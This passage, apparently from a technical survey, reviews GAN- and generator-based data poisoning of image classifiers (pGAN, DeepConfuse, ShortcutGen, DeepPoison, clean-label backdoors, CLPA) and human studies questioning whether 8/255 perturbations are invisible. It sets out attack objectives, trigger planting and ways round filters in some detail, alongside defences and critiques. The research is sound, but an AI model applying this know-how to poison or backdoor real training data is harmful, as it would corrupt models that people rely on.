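Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, report that pGAN lowers accuracy less than plain label flipping. In the original pGAN paper, this is only an expectation. It may well be right, but the experiment compared pGAN with the cautious version of label flipping, and pGAN was more effective.

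### Labels, knowledge and larger images

pGAN's attacker chooses the labels, and this matters more for some samples than for others. A 5 with a slightly unusual top stroke can reasonably carry the label 5. An image that plainly shows a 3 can't, and a person checking the labels could reject it however natural the handwriting looks. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* illustrates the problem with photographs: in a poisoned image from an earlier backdoor attack, the label "airplane" is obviously wrong. pGAN's discriminator offers some protection, because it compares each sample with genuine images of the chosen class, but this protection weakens as α falls.

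In the experiments, the attacker also knew the training data, the features and the learning algorithm, and in the two-class tests the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim's model. Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that pGAN could also work with a surrogate that differs from the victim's model. The ten-digit attack supports this a little, since its surrogate covered only two of the victim's ten classes, but the two networks were otherwise very similar.

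Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, applied pGAN to CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs have about four times as many values per image. They were testing a defence, so their figures measure how well it detected pGAN's samples, not how much accuracy the victim lost. The defence enlarges a small set of trusted images with a conditional GAN, then trains a second GAN on the enlarged set. The second GAN's discriminator scores each image in the suspect data, and the defence flags those with unusually low scores.

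The defence correctly classified 78.3% of samples as clean or poisoned against pGAN at α = 0.5, with one poisoning sample for every five clean ones and trusted images equal to 20% of the training set. An older defence, which removes samples far from the centre of their class, classified 63.6% correctly. The new defence was more accurate against a clean-label attack on the same photographs, at 86.9%. Its accuracy against pGAN rose to 82.8% when the defender had 30% trusted data instead of 20%.

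pGAN's samples can pass a filter based on pixel distance and still differ from genuine images in ways that a trained network can partly learn. Chen and colleagues state that a higher α makes the samples harder for both defences to detect. This agrees with the intended trade-off, but they ran their comparison only at α = 0.5, so it doesn't show how quickly detection improves as α falls, or what the attacker gains in return.

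GANs can also give an attacker more data. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the updates to a server, which combines them. A malicious participant may have only a few samples, so the PoisonGAN attack generates more images that resemble them, using a discriminator initialized from the shared model. The participant then flips labels as before.

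*A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) compares label flipping with and without extra GAN-generated images, which made up 10% of each malicious participant's data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the generated images gave almost no advantage to an attacker who already had real images to mislabel. The largest gap on either data set was 0.39 points, in a Fashion-MNIST series where accuracy fell from 87.97% to 85.48% with label flipping alone and to 85.09% with the generated images added.

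### Realistic images with wrong labels

An attacker who has no real images to spare and doesn't know the victim's model can still poison training data with mislabeled GAN images. In *Poisonous Label Attack*, Liu, Li and Li (2021) trained a conditional GAN to produce convincing images, then gave those images wrong labels. They tested the attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the same data sets as pGAN. pGAN generates images that are hard to classify under a fixed label, whereas this attack can use images typical of their class because the harm comes from the wrong label.

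Liu and colleagues derived a rough prediction of how much the victim's probability of giving a correct answer should fall:

a = cβR / (p + cβR).

Here R is the poison fraction, β is the share of generated images with a wrong label, and p is the probability of finding the genuine sample in the training data. The factor c measures how well the generated images match the real ones. It appears as α in the paper but is unrelated to pGAN's realism weight. If c is close to zero, the damage is too, however many labels are wrong.

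Their four generators had values of c from 0.362, for a basic conditional GAN, to 0.926, for their own enhanced design. If R = 0.2, p = 0.8 and every label is wrong, the formula predicts a fall of about 8 percentage points with the basic generator and 19 with the enhanced one. The experiments showed the same trend. Accuracy on the target class fell sharply with the two most realistic generators, and the enhanced design did the most harm.

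More realistic images make this attack stronger. A network can learn an unconvincing 0 labelled 7 as a separate case because it lies away from the real 0s, but the label on a convincing one directly conflicts with those of the real 0s around it. The attack is hidden from someone who looks only at the pictures, but a person who compares each picture with its label will see the mistake at once.

The choice of wrong label mattered too. Liu and colleagues first tried assigning labels evenly at random, which made 90% of them wrong because there were ten classes. When they combined these labels with images from an ordinary conditional GAN, the predicted damage rarely appeared. Random mistakes partly cancel out, and deep networks tolerate them well. Accuracy fell much faster under an uneven scheme in which every label was wrong. The formula can't account for this, since β rose only from 0.9 to 1,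 so the pattern of the mistakes must matter as well as their number.

Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the victim's loss and its test accuracy, although accuracy did vary with the probability that the network gave to the correct label. This matters for pGAN, whose generator is trained to raise the loss, because a loss can rise without many new errors. In a two-class problem, nine samples with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 10 average 1.09, with a single mistake among them. Ten samples with a loss of 0.8 have a lower average, but the classifier gets all ten wrong. The generator may therefore raise the loss mainly through a few extreme samples, which is another reason to treat pGAN's objective as a rough guide to the damage.

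Singkorapoom (2022), in the master's thesis *An Analysis of Deep Learning Model’s Robustness against GANS-based Poisoning Attack* at Chulalongkorn University, extended the wrong-label attack from small grey pictures to chest X-rays, where an untrained person couldn't easily spot a wrong label. Singkorapoom trained five pretrained image networks to distinguish healthy lungs from pneumonia, then updated them on mislabelled synthetic X-rays. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, resisted the attack best. Singkorapoom takes this as a sign that such ideas make models more robust, but five networks and one kind of image are limited evidence for that conclusion.

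*PoiCGAN* (2026) alters images and labels together in federated learning and tries to offset the weaknesses of altering only one. It argues that clean-label samples often have features too faint for the model to learn, while flipped labels make a malicious participant's model behave in obviously abnormal ways.

*CLPA* (2022) uses only correctly labelled images as poison. Every classifier gets some genuine, correctly labelled images wrong, and CLPA treats these as naturally occurring poison. It trains a GAN in two phases to generate more of them, using a loss that pulls each generated image towards some examples and pushes it away from others. The attack lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and its samples got past a defence that looks for unusual directions of variation in the data. If the images are as plausible to people as the paper reports, CLPA removes one of pGAN's main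 limits, the need for the attacker to control the labels.

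## Generators that alter real images

A generator can also alter a real image. The original label usually still fits, and anyone who has both versions can measure the change. These attacks differ mainly in how they limit the change. One early design sets no limit, while others cap the change to each pixel, penalise large changes, or restrict the output to images that a GAN can generate. Several include a discriminator, though only some of these are GANs.

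### An autoencoder with no limit on the change

The autoencoder attack that Yang and colleagues published in 2017 starts from a real image with a wrong label, such as a handwritten 5 labelled 6. The attacker needs to know the exact weights of the model under attack. Each round has four steps:

1. The model updates its weights on the current poisoning sample.
2. The program measures the updated model's loss on a group of ordinary images, and the gradients of that loss.
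3. It compares this loss with the one from the previous round. The difference serves as a reward that weights the gradients, and the weighted gradients update the autoencoder.
4. The autoencoder turns the poisoning sample into its next version.

The rounds end when the loss stops rising.

The attack by Yang and colleagues is not a GAN because the model under attack, which they call the "discriminator", never estimates whether an image is genuine.

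No constraint kept the image close to the original, but the 5 labelled 6 still resembled a 5 at the end. The slower baseline, which tests one pixel at a time, produced a similar image. When the baseline started from random pixels labelled 6, it produced a fuzzy figure close to a 6. Yang and colleagues had expected something very unlike a 6. They suggest that a sample does most harm when its structure is roughly right and its details are wrong. On CIFAR-10, a bird labelled "cat" turned into a pattern they found hard to identify.

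The attack cut the accuracy of a small digit classifier from 96.82% to as low as 16.59%, and that of a CIFAR-10 network from 71.20% to as low as 20.74%. The test was unusually favourable to the attack because the model had finished its normal training and then updated on the poisoning sample alone, with no clean images in the same update to counteract it. Even an unaltered digit with a wrong label reduced accuracy to about 70% in one such test. Yang and colleagues concede that regular retraining on a much larger scale could weaken the attack.

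The speed advantage also depended on the setting. The 239-fold speedup was on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 ordinary images used to measure the loss. On handwritten digits, with ten such images, the autoencoder took 3.84 seconds per sample and the baseline took 4.18.

The same paper describes a simple way to catch the attack. A mislabelled sample produces a large loss when the model trains on it, so the developer can count how often the loss passes a threshold and check the model's accuracy when the count gets too high. On the handwritten digits, the smallest loss from a poisoning sample was clearly above the largest loss from a normal one, so a threshold set between them would have separated the two groups completely.

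### DeepConfuse and the hard limit

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, built a limit on the noise into the generator. Their attack, DeepConfuse, also uses an encoder-decoder network, but the network produces noise to add to the image, and the labels stay the same. Its last layer computes ε·tanh(u), where u is the layer's raw output and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.032, a raw output of 2 changes the pixel by 0.031, and a raw output of 200 changes it by 0.032. The noise can't exceed ε, so the attacker doesn't need to clip it after each step.

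The generator alters every image in the training set. Write S for the clean images and S + g(S) for the same images with the generator's noise. The attacker's problem is

max over g of L(S, ŵ)

subject to ŵ = arg min over w of L(S + g(S), w).

This is the two-level problem again, with the clean training images taking the place of a separate test set.

In a GAN, the two networks take turns, each responding to the other's current state. When Feng and colleagues tried this here, neither network converged. The generator's success depends on what its noise does to a classifier over a whole course of training, so the classifier's current state is a poor guide. They therefore separated the updates:

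1. A classifier with random initial parameters trains on the noisy images while the generator stays fixed. The program records the batch and the parameters wᵢ at each step.
2. The program goes back over the record. At each step it works out where one update on the noisy batch would take the parameters: w′ = wᵢ − η∇L(x + g(x), wᵢ), where η is the step size and x + g(x) now uses the latest version of the generator.
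3. It adjusts the generator to raise L(x, w′), the loss of those parameters on the clean batch, and then discards w′.
4. A new classifier starts from random parameters, and the cycle repeats. The experiments used 500 cycles.

Feng and colleagues call the second step a pseudo-update. They borrowed the idea from reinforcement learning, where a separate copy of a network, updated less often, keeps training stable. A version that uses less memory keeps no record. Instead, one copy of the generator supplies the noise for the classifier while a second copy learns, and the second replaces the first at the end of the cycle.

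A first-order approximation shows what kind of noise this procedure favours:

L(x, w′) ≈ L(x, wᵢ) − η ∇L(x, wᵢ)·∇L(x + g(x), wᵢ).

The generator cannot change the first term on the right, so it can act only through the product of the two gradients. If the clean and noisy images move the parameters in similar directions, the product is positive, and training on the noisy image also lowers the loss on the clean one. The generator is trained to produce noise that makes the product negative. Suppose the clean gradient is (1, 0), the noisy one is (−0.5, 1) and η is 0.1. One step on the noisy image then raises the loss on the clean image by about 0.05. Witches' Brew also steers gradients, but to cause one chosen mistake.

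DeepConfuse is not a GAN, and Feng and colleagues themselves contrast it with GANs. It has no network that compares noisy images with genuine ones, so only the limit ε keeps the changes small.

### What a classifier learns from the noise

Feng and colleagues tested DeepConfuse on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class subset of ImageNet containing 2,600 training photographs of bulbuls (a kind of songbird) and jellyfish. They repeated each experiment ten times.

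| Data | ε | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% |

The ImageNet result is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it varied by about 11 points between runs, and the test set had only 100 photographs. The most striking figure, 0.25% on MNIST, came with the loosest limit, an ε of 0.3, which lets every pixel move almost a third of the way from black to white. Feng and colleagues describe their noise as imperceptible, but they support this only with the limits and some sample images, and did not test it on people. The description is more believable for CIFAR-10, where the limit was 0.032, or about 8/255.

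One experiment tested why the attack works by giving the poisoned classifiers the noise without the images. They still predicted the right label for 95.15% of the noise patterns made from MNIST test images, 93.00% for the ImageNet subset and 72.98% for CIFAR-10. The noise encoded the class, so a classifier could do well in training by recognizing the noise without learning what the images show. Clean test images lack that noise. The generator had not been trained on the test images, so it could also encode the class of new images from the same dataset.

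The noise's effect did not depend much on the victim's model. On MNIST, it also worked against random forests and support vector machines, which are not neural networks. On the photographs, it worked against several larger image networks.

A small change to the objective also lets the attacker choose which mistakes the classifier makes. The generator then lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the right one. Feng and colleagues tried to make a classifier label each digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. The classifier made the intended mistake 79.7% of the time, and its accuracy was 1.48%. The ordinary version of the attack reduced accuracy slightly more but never produced the intended mistakes.

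Feng and colleagues' method has to alter every training image. This suits the user they had in mind, an organisation that must release data for peer assessment but doesn't want the recipients to build a good model from it.

### ShortcutGen and the untrained classifier

DeepConfuse is slow, because each cycle trains a new classifier. van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, measured ten days of training for CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card. Their own generator, ShortcutGen, took two hours on the same card, or two and a half with an extra step that varies the images. It saves time by never updating the second network at all. That network is an image classifier with random weights, and it stays as it is while the generator learns to minimise

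L(F(x + G(x)), y),

where F is the untrained classifier, G(x) is the noise and y is the correct label. The noise stays within 8/255.

The attack lowers a loss rather than raising it. For a photograph of a cat, the generator searches for noise that makes F output "cat". F has never learned anything about cats, so this noise has nothing to do with real ones. The victim's model also starts with random weights and can quickly learn the same arbitrary signal. Its training loss is then low, and learning from the content of the photograph would reduce it little further.

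The attack needed an untrained network. With a well-trained classifier instead, it lowered the victim's accuracy by only 2%. Van Vlijmen and colleagues conjecture that a trained classifier leads the generator to features that help to recognise the class, which makes the altered images useful training data. The noise-only test on DeepConfuse fits this explanation well.

The ShortcutGen paper calls F a "randomly-initialized discriminator", but F doesn't separate genuine samples from generated ones or compete with the generator, so ShortcutGen is not a GAN either.

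A ResNet-18 that reached 94.09% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 ended at 10.45% when trained on ShortcutGen's images, about the level of random guessing, compared with 13.34% for DeepConfuse. However, accuracy on ShortcutGen's images peaked at 60.96% after four passes through the data, so a victim who stopped early would have kept a usable model. A version of ShortcutGen that varies the images while training the generator, as victims often do when training their own models, lowered the peak to 39.19%, but the final accuracy was much higher, at 36.04%.

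Van Vlijmen and colleagues then merged the two versions by taking the larger value at each pixel. Training on the merged images gave a final accuracy of 6.42% and a peak of 41.02%. Each merged value comes from an image within the 8/255 limit, so the merged image is within it too. Merging therefore lowered the final accuracy without raising the limit, though the merged noise may use more of the change the limit allows. Four other networks trained on the same images ended with accuracies between 5.87% and 13.58%.

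Once trained, the generator needs only the image, not its label. A service could therefore protect users' photographs without asking what they show. The generator would have to work on images unlike its training data, though, and so far it does this poorly. On MNIST, the merged version of a generator trained on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy from 100% to 86.59%. On a subset of ImageNet, accuracy started at 89.60%, and no version brought it below 83.60%.

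If the noise works as a code for the class, an attacker can also design that code directly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for making data useless for training, groups several later attacks that need neither a generator nor gradients. One adds patterns that are linearly separable by class, another blurs the images, and a third pushes a single pixel to an extreme value. Methods that assign a pattern to each class need the labels, so ShortcutGen still has the advantage of working without them.

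### DeepPoison

*DeepPoison* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the designers of De-Pois) uses a GAN to hide one class's features inside images of another. Its test on faces added features of one man, Ted Williams, to photographs of another, Abdulaziz Kamilov. The altered photographs should still look like Kamilov, but a model that trains on them is apparently meant to mistake unaltered photographs of Williams for Kamilov. The attacker doesn't have to put a trigger on the test image, so this is a targeted attack and not a backdoor, although the paper refers to "trigger samples".

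The generator receives random numbers along with features of the original image, and it produces a perturbation. Its objective has three parts:

loss = GAN loss + a × feature distance + b × pixel distance.

The GAN loss comes from a discriminator that compares altered images with originals. The feature distance measures how far the altered image's features, extracted by part of the target model, are from those of the class to be hidden in it. The pixel distance measures how far the altered image is from the original. Feature collision also uses the feature and pixel distances, and both methods penalize the pixel distance instead of setting a hard limit on it. *DeepPoison* counts the target model as a second discriminator, but only the first discriminator tests whether an image looks genuine.

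Chen and colleagues report success rates of up to 91.74% on face photographs with 7% of the samples poisoned. They also report that DeepPoison beat seven other attacks on all four of their data sets. These comparisons use the same poison fraction for each attack, but do not match how visible the changes are. Some of the other attacks paste a small patch, a pair of glasses or a watermark onto each image.

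The main experiments also used just one pair of classes for each data set. On MNIST, the main experiment put features of 9s into 4s, and these two digits are among the easiest to confuse. Further tests on other pairs showed that the success rate rose with the similarity between the two classes, so a pair of faces with little in common might be harder to attack. The paper leaves the question of how useful the model is after the attack to future work.

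The claim that DeepPoison's images are indistinguishable from genuine ones "by both defensive methods and manual visual inspection" has weak visual support. It rests on a row of example pictures, and nobody asked a group of people to pick out the altered photographs. Chen and colleagues remark that the samples from DeepPoison and four of its rivals look like images of reduced quality. A viewer who notices reduced quality has noticed a difference, even if it wouldn't arouse suspicion.

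There is more evidence about automatic checks. On digits and small photographs, the experimenters used a network that reconstructs each image and flags those it reconstructs badly. On faces, they looked for groups of images with unusual features. DeepPoison kept a high success rate after both checks, while the attacks with glasses and watermarks mostly failed. The check for groups is particularly effective against those attacks because every poisoned face carries the same object, so the poisoned images form one group.

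Chen and colleagues also used a t-test to try to show that DeepPoison was more effective than four other inconspicuous attacks. They tested the hypothesis that DeepPoison was less effective, using the outputs for 1,000 samples, and treated any p-value above 0.05 as proof that the hypothesis was false. This reverses the meaning of a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. A high p-value means that the data are compatible with the hypothesis.

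Seven of the eight p-values that Chen and colleagues report lie between 0.06 and 0.57, too high to reject the hypothesis that DeepPoison was worse. The eighth, from a comparison with the Hidden Trigger attack with no defence in place, is 0.03. They treat this as the one exception to DeepPoison's superiority, but by the usual reading it is the only result in DeepPoison's favour. Correcting this mistake leaves the measured success rates unchanged but removes the statistical support for ranking DeepPoison above these four rivals.

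### Moving part of the way towards another class

Limiting pixel changes is one way to keep an altered image plausible, but many pixels in a picture of a frog can change and it will still look like a frog. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry used a GAN to make such changes and compared them with changes under a norm limit.

Turner and colleagues wanted to plant a backdoor without using wrong labels. The simplest approach is to put the trigger, a small black-and-white square in the corner, on ordinary images of the target class. This barely works, because a network can recognise a picture of a plane without the square and so forms only a weak link between the square and the label. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They therefore made the images harder to classify before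 adding the trigger, so that the network would have to rely on it more.

Their GAN method uses the generator's latent space, the space of number lists z that the generator turns into images. Nearby lists give similar images, so a path from one list to another produces a gradual change. The attack has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary GAN on images of two classes, such as frogs and horses.
2. For a frog image x₁, find the list z₁ whose output G(z₁) is closest to it in ℓ2 distance, and do the same for a horse image x₂.
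3. Generate G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂), where τ sets how far the image moves towards the horse, and add the trigger.

(The paper prints the two weights in the opposite order, but its images follow this one.) The GAN's training objective has no term for harming a classifier. The attacker just uses the GAN to produce images, with τ in place of a perturbation budget, though a given τ doesn't correspond to a fixed number of pixel steps.

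Even at τ = 0, the generated image differs noticeably from the original because the generator can't reproduce every photograph exactly. Turner and colleagues tried values of τ up to 0.3 and judged that images usually remained plausible up to 0.2. On the deer class, values below 0.2 gave about the same success as adding the trigger to unaltered images. The attack became much more successful at 0.2 and above when 300 images, or 6% of the class, carried the trigger. The usable range was therefore narrow, because the images began to look wrong at about the same value of τ that made the attack work.

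For the norm-bounded version, they searched within a fixed distance of each image for the change that most increased the loss of a separate classifier. They tested ℓ∞ limits of 8, 16 and 32, and ℓ2 limits of 300, 600 and 1,200, on a scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 distance of 300, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 5.4.

Larger limits also made this attack stronger. With only 75 poisoned images, the middle and upper limits gave success rates above 70% on the plane class, while the trigger alone had almost no effect. Many images appeared to change class at the upper limits, but this was rare at the middle limits. At the lowest limits, the images looked much the same as the originals, even side by side.

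Both methods became stronger as their changes to the images grew, but the norm-bounded attack generally did better than interpolation, including at the settings Turner and colleagues chose for the full comparison (τ = 0.2 and an ℓ2 limit of 300). Its changes were also less visible. They describe the GAN images as "often heavily distorted", while the norm-bounded images at that limit showed no substantial difference.

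They explain this by noting that when someone uses the backdoor, the trigger appears on a clear picture of, say, a truck, and has to outweigh everything in the picture that indicates a truck. A norm-bounded change adds misleading features of other classes to the training image, so the network learns to rely on the trigger despite strong contrary evidence. Interpolation smooths the features out, so the network needs the trigger to classify the image but doesn't learn to make it outweigh contrary features.

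An experiment with random noise supports this explanation. Adding a little noise to the poisoned images strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it sharply, presumably because an image with no recognisable content contains nothing that competes with the trigger.

Neither method noticeably affected accuracy on clean images, except when the whole target class was poisoned. The trigger remained a visible mark, so the researchers also tested a fainter one that changed pixel values by at most 32 out of 255. Combined with the norm-bounded changes, this fainter trigger worked on every class when at least 6% of the class was poisoned. If the victim flipped and cropped the training images, a trigger in one corner usually failed, so the attacker had to put it in all four.

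Turner and colleagues accepted that a filter might flag their images as unusual. They required only that a person checking a flagged image would find its label believable, because ordinary data sets contain plenty of poor pictures. To test this, they trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to find the poisoned images whose labels were least likely. They judged that none of the 20 least likely GAN images was clearly mislabelled, but they knew which images were poisoned.

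### Imitating images that classifiers get wrong

CLPA has no pixel limit and no base image, so like pGAN it generates whole samples. But it also resembles interpolation in that it searches for correctly labelled pictures that are hard to classify. *CLPA* argues that attacks with distorted images or wrong labels lose much of their effect in practice, because visual inspection and data cleaning remove the samples. An attack with less harmful samples could therefore do more damage overall if more of them survive.

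The ImageNet experiments began with BigGAN, a large GAN already trained on that collection, which could produce convincing pictures of a requested class. A second phase adjusted it with a triplet loss, which usually has the form

max(0, d₊ − d₋ + m),

where d₊ is the distance from the sample to an example that it should resemble, d₋ is the distance to one that it should not, and m is a margin. With m = 1, a sample at distances of 2 and 2.5 has a loss of 0.5. If it moves to within 1 of the first example, the loss falls to zero and the pull stops.

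Hard examples with correct labels are normally good training data, but they may do harm when there are too many of them. A few birds that look like planes help a classifier tell the two apart, while a large number could move the decision boundary so far that real planes end up on the wrong side. If so, the attack depends on producing many examples from one small region, which is easier for a GAN than for someone searching through real photographs.

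### What restrains each generator

The table compares the methods by what limits their samples and by the evidence that people or filters would miss them.

| Method | Base image | Type of limit | Label | Evidence of stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder of Yang and colleagues (not a GAN) | Yes, as a starting point | None | Wrong | None; a check on the loss separated the samples on MNIST |
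| DeepConfuse, Feng and colleagues (not a GAN) | Yes | Hard limit per pixel, from 0.032 to 0.3 | Right | The limit and sample pictures |
| ShortcutGen, van Vlijmen and colleagues (not a GAN) | Yes | Hard limit of 8/255 per pixel | Right | The limit alone |
| DeepPoison, Chen and colleagues (GAN) | Yes | Penalty on pixel distance, and a discriminator | Right | Sample pictures; high success after two automatic checks |
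| Latent interpolation, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (GAN) | Yes, redrawn by the generator | Interpolation distance τ | Right | The experimenters' own inspection; images often distorted |
| *CLPA* (GAN) | No | Similarity to naturally misclassified images | Right | Reported as plausible to people; passed one automatic defence |

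## Why people notice poisons made without a limit

Most of the attacks in the table constrain their samples with a hard limit, a penalty or a discriminator. Without any of these, the attacker's program optimizes only for harm, and the images often degrade into noise. How much a constraint weakens the attack depends partly on what made the unconstrained images look odd.

### An objective that rewards only harm

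An attacker can start from a real photograph and change its pixel values step by step in whichever direction does more damage to the victim's model. The objective depends on the image only through its effect on the model's parameters, so it doesn't measure whether the result still looks like a photograph. Almost every combination of an image's 3,072 values looks like noise, so changes made without regard to appearance usually add noise.

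Large values also tend to do more harm. In a classifier whose last layer is linear, one sample contributes this much to the gradient for the weights of class k:

(pₖ − yₖ) · f(x).

Here f(x) is again the image's list of features, pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 if k is the sample's label and 0 otherwise. The factor in brackets never exceeds 1 in size. Once the model is completely wrong about a sample, the sample can pull harder on the weights only if its features grow. (The ceiling of 0.28 for logistic regression covers only the pull along the direction of the parameters themselves. At right angles to it, larger values still pull harder.)

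A low poison fraction gives an attacker more reason to use large values. Suppose the attacker wants training to settle at bad parameters, where the clean data have an average gradient g. With three poisoning samples for every hundred clean ones, each poisoning sample has to contribute about −33g on average to cancel the clean gradient. Some of this can come from making the poisoning gradients all point the same way, since clean gradients partly cancel each other out, but the rest has to come from larger gradients.

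The search may also continue until pixel values reach the edge of the allowed range. If brightening a pixel always increases the harm, every step brightens it until it reaches the maximum, while the pixel next to it may go to black. If harm grew in proportion to each change, the most harmful image would have every red, green and blue value at 0 or 1, which allows only eight colours. Real networks are less simple, and the search can settle much earlier. For example, the autoencoder attack from 2017 had no limit, but its handwritten 5 still looked like a 5.

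### Noise, lost content and wrong labels

If a frog is still recognisable in a photograph covered in coloured speckle, a viewer can see that something is wrong but also confirm that the label "frog" is right. If the speckle hides the frog completely, nobody can check the label, and the image looks out of place among pictures of animals and vehicles. A clear picture of a frog may also be labelled "truck".

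A limit on pixel changes reduces noise and usually preserves content, but it doesn't hide a wrong label. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* that backdoor attacks with well-hidden triggers can still be detected if the attacker changes the labels, because the label then contradicts the picture.

Xiang and colleagues also argue that generated images contain artefacts of their own, which make a trigger harder to identify. Many developers now add synthetic images to small training sets, so a slightly odd picture in such a set is weaker evidence of an attack.

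### One attack with and without restraints

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, ran the same attack with and without a limit on perturbation. They optimised the poisoning samples directly with gradients and used no GAN. The victim model was a linear layer trained to classify CIFAR-10 on top of a frozen network that had already learned to extract features from unlabelled images. In the attack, called gradient cancelling, they chose parameters for this layer that classify badly, then adjusted the samples so that training would converge to those parameters. Each sample started as a genuine image and kept its label.

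The attacker added 1,500 samples to 50,000 clean ones, a ratio of 3%. The frozen network had learned its features from either CIFAR-10 or, in the transfer-learning case, ImageNet.

| Source of the features | Accuracy without poison | Drop, no restraints | Drop, with restraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 29.54 points | 2.50 points |
| ImageNet (transfer learning) | 93.03% | 39.35 points | 4.40 points |

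The unrestrained samples had no recognisable content. With restraints, the attack lost about nine tenths of its effect.

Lu and colleagues imposed two restraints together, a penalty on the squared ℓ2 distance from the original image and clipping to the range of the clean data, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Clipping may well have mattered a lot, because the unrestrained samples had values about 100 times as large as clean ones, or 290 times in the transfer-learning case. An ordinary image file can't store such values. The drop of 29.54 points requires an attacker who can put arbitrary numbers into the training data, so it doesn't show how much harm a visibly altered image with ordinary pixel values could do.

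The values shrank as the attacker added more samples, as expected from the arithmetic of cancelling gradients. With one poisoning sample for every clean one, they were 5 times as large as normal, or 14 times in transfer learning. At that ratio, the restrained attack on the CIFAR-10 features lowered accuracy by 14.38 points, and the unrestrained attack lowered it by 36.56.

Feature matching, another attack in the same paper, allows a more gradual comparison. It identifies harmful features, then searches for images that produce them while staying close to genuine images. At the 3% ratio, reducing the weight on closeness from 0.25 to 0.05 increased the drop from 6.30 to 14.37 points. It also took the values from the normal range to 5.5 times that size. Lu and colleagues judged that people could easily pick out the noisier images.

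In transfer learning, a minority of the feature-matching samples caused most of the damage. With a weight of 0.25, 181 of the 1,500 samples had abnormally large values. Removing them cut the drop from 21.53 points to 7.21.

When the experimenters inserted poisoned features directly into the training of the linear layer, values about four times the normal size lowered accuracy by 36.61 points, so the features didn't have to be extreme. The hard part was finding ordinary-looking images that a frozen network would turn into those features.

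This difficulty is partly specific to frozen networks. Lu and colleagues report that when the victim trains the whole network, gradient cancelling leaves the content of the images largely intact even without explicit restraints. Adding restraints in that case weakens the attack by only about 10 points at the 3% ratio, compared with 27 for frozen networks.

Training a GAN to harm a classifier can also push its output away from natural images. However, the generator usually ends in a layer that confines the output to valid pixel values, so it can't produce values 100 times too large. A similarity penalty keeps each sample close to one base image, while a discriminator only pushes samples to resemble genuine data, which may leave more room for harm. The image tests of pGAN measured error only at α = 0.1 and above, so they don't compare error with and without the discriminator. The loss that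 Lu and colleagues measured probably occurs with GANs too, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same size.

### Where the 8/255 claim comes from

Papers on poisoning often describe changes of up to 8/255 per value as imperceptible. In their comparison of peak accuracies, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues write that previous studies "have determined" this, citing *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021). That paper introduced noise that lowers the training loss on an image almost to zero, so that the model has nothing left to learn from it. It attributes the claim that people cannot see such changes to "previous studies in adversarial research", without naming any.

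This kind of borrowing was already common. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model. Of these, 27 measured the changes with pixel norms. Half of the 27 used norms because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

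Researchers have since tested people directly, mostly with adversarial examples rather than poisoning samples. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and asked each to judge whether 50 bird photographs had been altered. Most answers were correct for changes of 4/255, and over 80% were correct at 8/255. Changes of 1/255 and 2/255 were much harder to spot. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice for an attack to count as truly successful.

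*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection rates for its own attack on models that interpret images and text. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one. They identified 27.4% of the altered images at a limit of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

The two tasks differed in ways that could explain much of this gap. Redgrave and Czajka first showed their participants a clean photograph of a bird and a heavily altered one. Their 50 photographs were ten pictures in five versions each, so an attentive person could compare the versions. The attacks also differed, and whether people notice a change depends on its pattern as well as its size.

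In a test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, changes with the same limit (ε) differed greatly in visibility. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255. The experimenters told them that exactly half were altered, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice the changes unprompted.

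In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pictures with altered versions placed beside them. A rating of 1 meant no visible difference, 2 a visible but not annoying one, and 3 an annoying one. The average rating stayed below 2 for perturbation limits up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. An average below 2 is weak evidence that a change is imperceptible, since an average of 1.5 could mean that half the viewers saw it.

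It is therefore unsafe to assume that a change of 8/255 is invisible. These tests also leave a gap, because Redgrave and Czajka used 224×224 pictures of birds, while many of the poisoning results at this limit come from the 32×32 pictures in CIFAR-10.

### Why norms fail as measures of visibility

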